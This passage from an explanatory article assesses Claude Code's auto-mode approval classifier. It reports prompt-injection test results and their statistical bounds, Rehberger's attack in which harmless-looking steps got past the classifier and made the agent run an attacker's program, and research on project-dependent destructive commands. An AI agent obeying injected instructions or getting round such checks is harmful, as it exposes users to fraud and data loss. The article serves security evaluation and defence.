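Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

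### No successes in 720 attempts

Prompt injection differs from a careless command because an attacker is trying to get past the defences. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

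With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. In Codex's comparable mode, which uses a reviewing model, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewing model by the time Anthropic published the results.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

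$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 720$ this gives a bound of 0.42%. But the ten runs of a scenario repeat the same attack on the same model, so they are probably not independent. In the extreme case, where an attack either always works or never does, nine of the ten runs add no information, so $n$ is effectively 72 and the bound is 4.1%. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how much the runs of a scenario vary.

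Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, and they did not change during the test. A real attacker can study the current product and keep changing the attack until it works.

Repeated attempts made injection much more likely to succeed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt in one graphical setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models resist injection much better. The Decoder reported that in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

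The test also could not show much about what auto mode contributes. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. The models themselves resisted almost every attack, leaving very few for the classifier to prevent.

### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

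On 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, run an attacker's program. The classifier reviewed a series of steps, each of which looked harmless.

Rehberger tried three variants five times each and reported success rates of 60% to 80%, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four out of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but "not comprehensive".

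The sample is small, but ten successes in fifteen runs would be almost impossible if attacks like these worked 4% of the time or less. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the commissioned test, because that test measured an average over a fixed collection of attacks. Rehberger built one specifically to defeat auto mode, and an attacker needs only one that works.

In a few runs, the classifier made things worse by blocking the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A classifier that cannot read tool results may lack the information that explains why the agent is trying to stop the code, though the cause in these runs is not certain.

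Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed and closed the report as "Informative". In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic regards auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The company's documentation also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

Other parts of the documentation are less cautious. In March, Anthropic advised running auto mode in an isolated environment. By September, its table of common set-ups listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", and described a sandbox or container as an additional defence. Rehberger argues that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access. The attack supports Rehberger's position over the table's advice, at least for an agent that reads material from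 strangers.

Earlier in August, Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, had accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands had still passed. He also asked for independent confirmation of the injection results. Rehberger's attack suggests this caution was justified.

Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Someone who clicks through every prompt, or bypasses permissions altogether, is very probably safer with the classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command carefully. The classifier gives neither user the guarantee of a sound sandbox, which limits the actions it covers no matter what an attacker writes.

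### Commands whose effects depend on the project

A better classifier would still have trouble with commands whose text does not show what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The project's build file defines what "clear out" means, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

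The researchers created 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer that read only the request and command could not tell them apart. With the six existing approval systems they tested, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so these runs do not measure Anthropic's own model.

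Wu and colleagues propose a system, Caper, that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there and gives a reviewing model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets that the command read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and only 1.0% of the harmless tasks paired with them were blocked.

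This approach would suit planning well, because agents often need to run tests or build a program before they can propose a plan. A planning mode could do without having the reviewer judge file changes, since it could discard every change to the source files. It could not take back anything a command sent over the network, which is why Caper blocks outside connections while the command runs.
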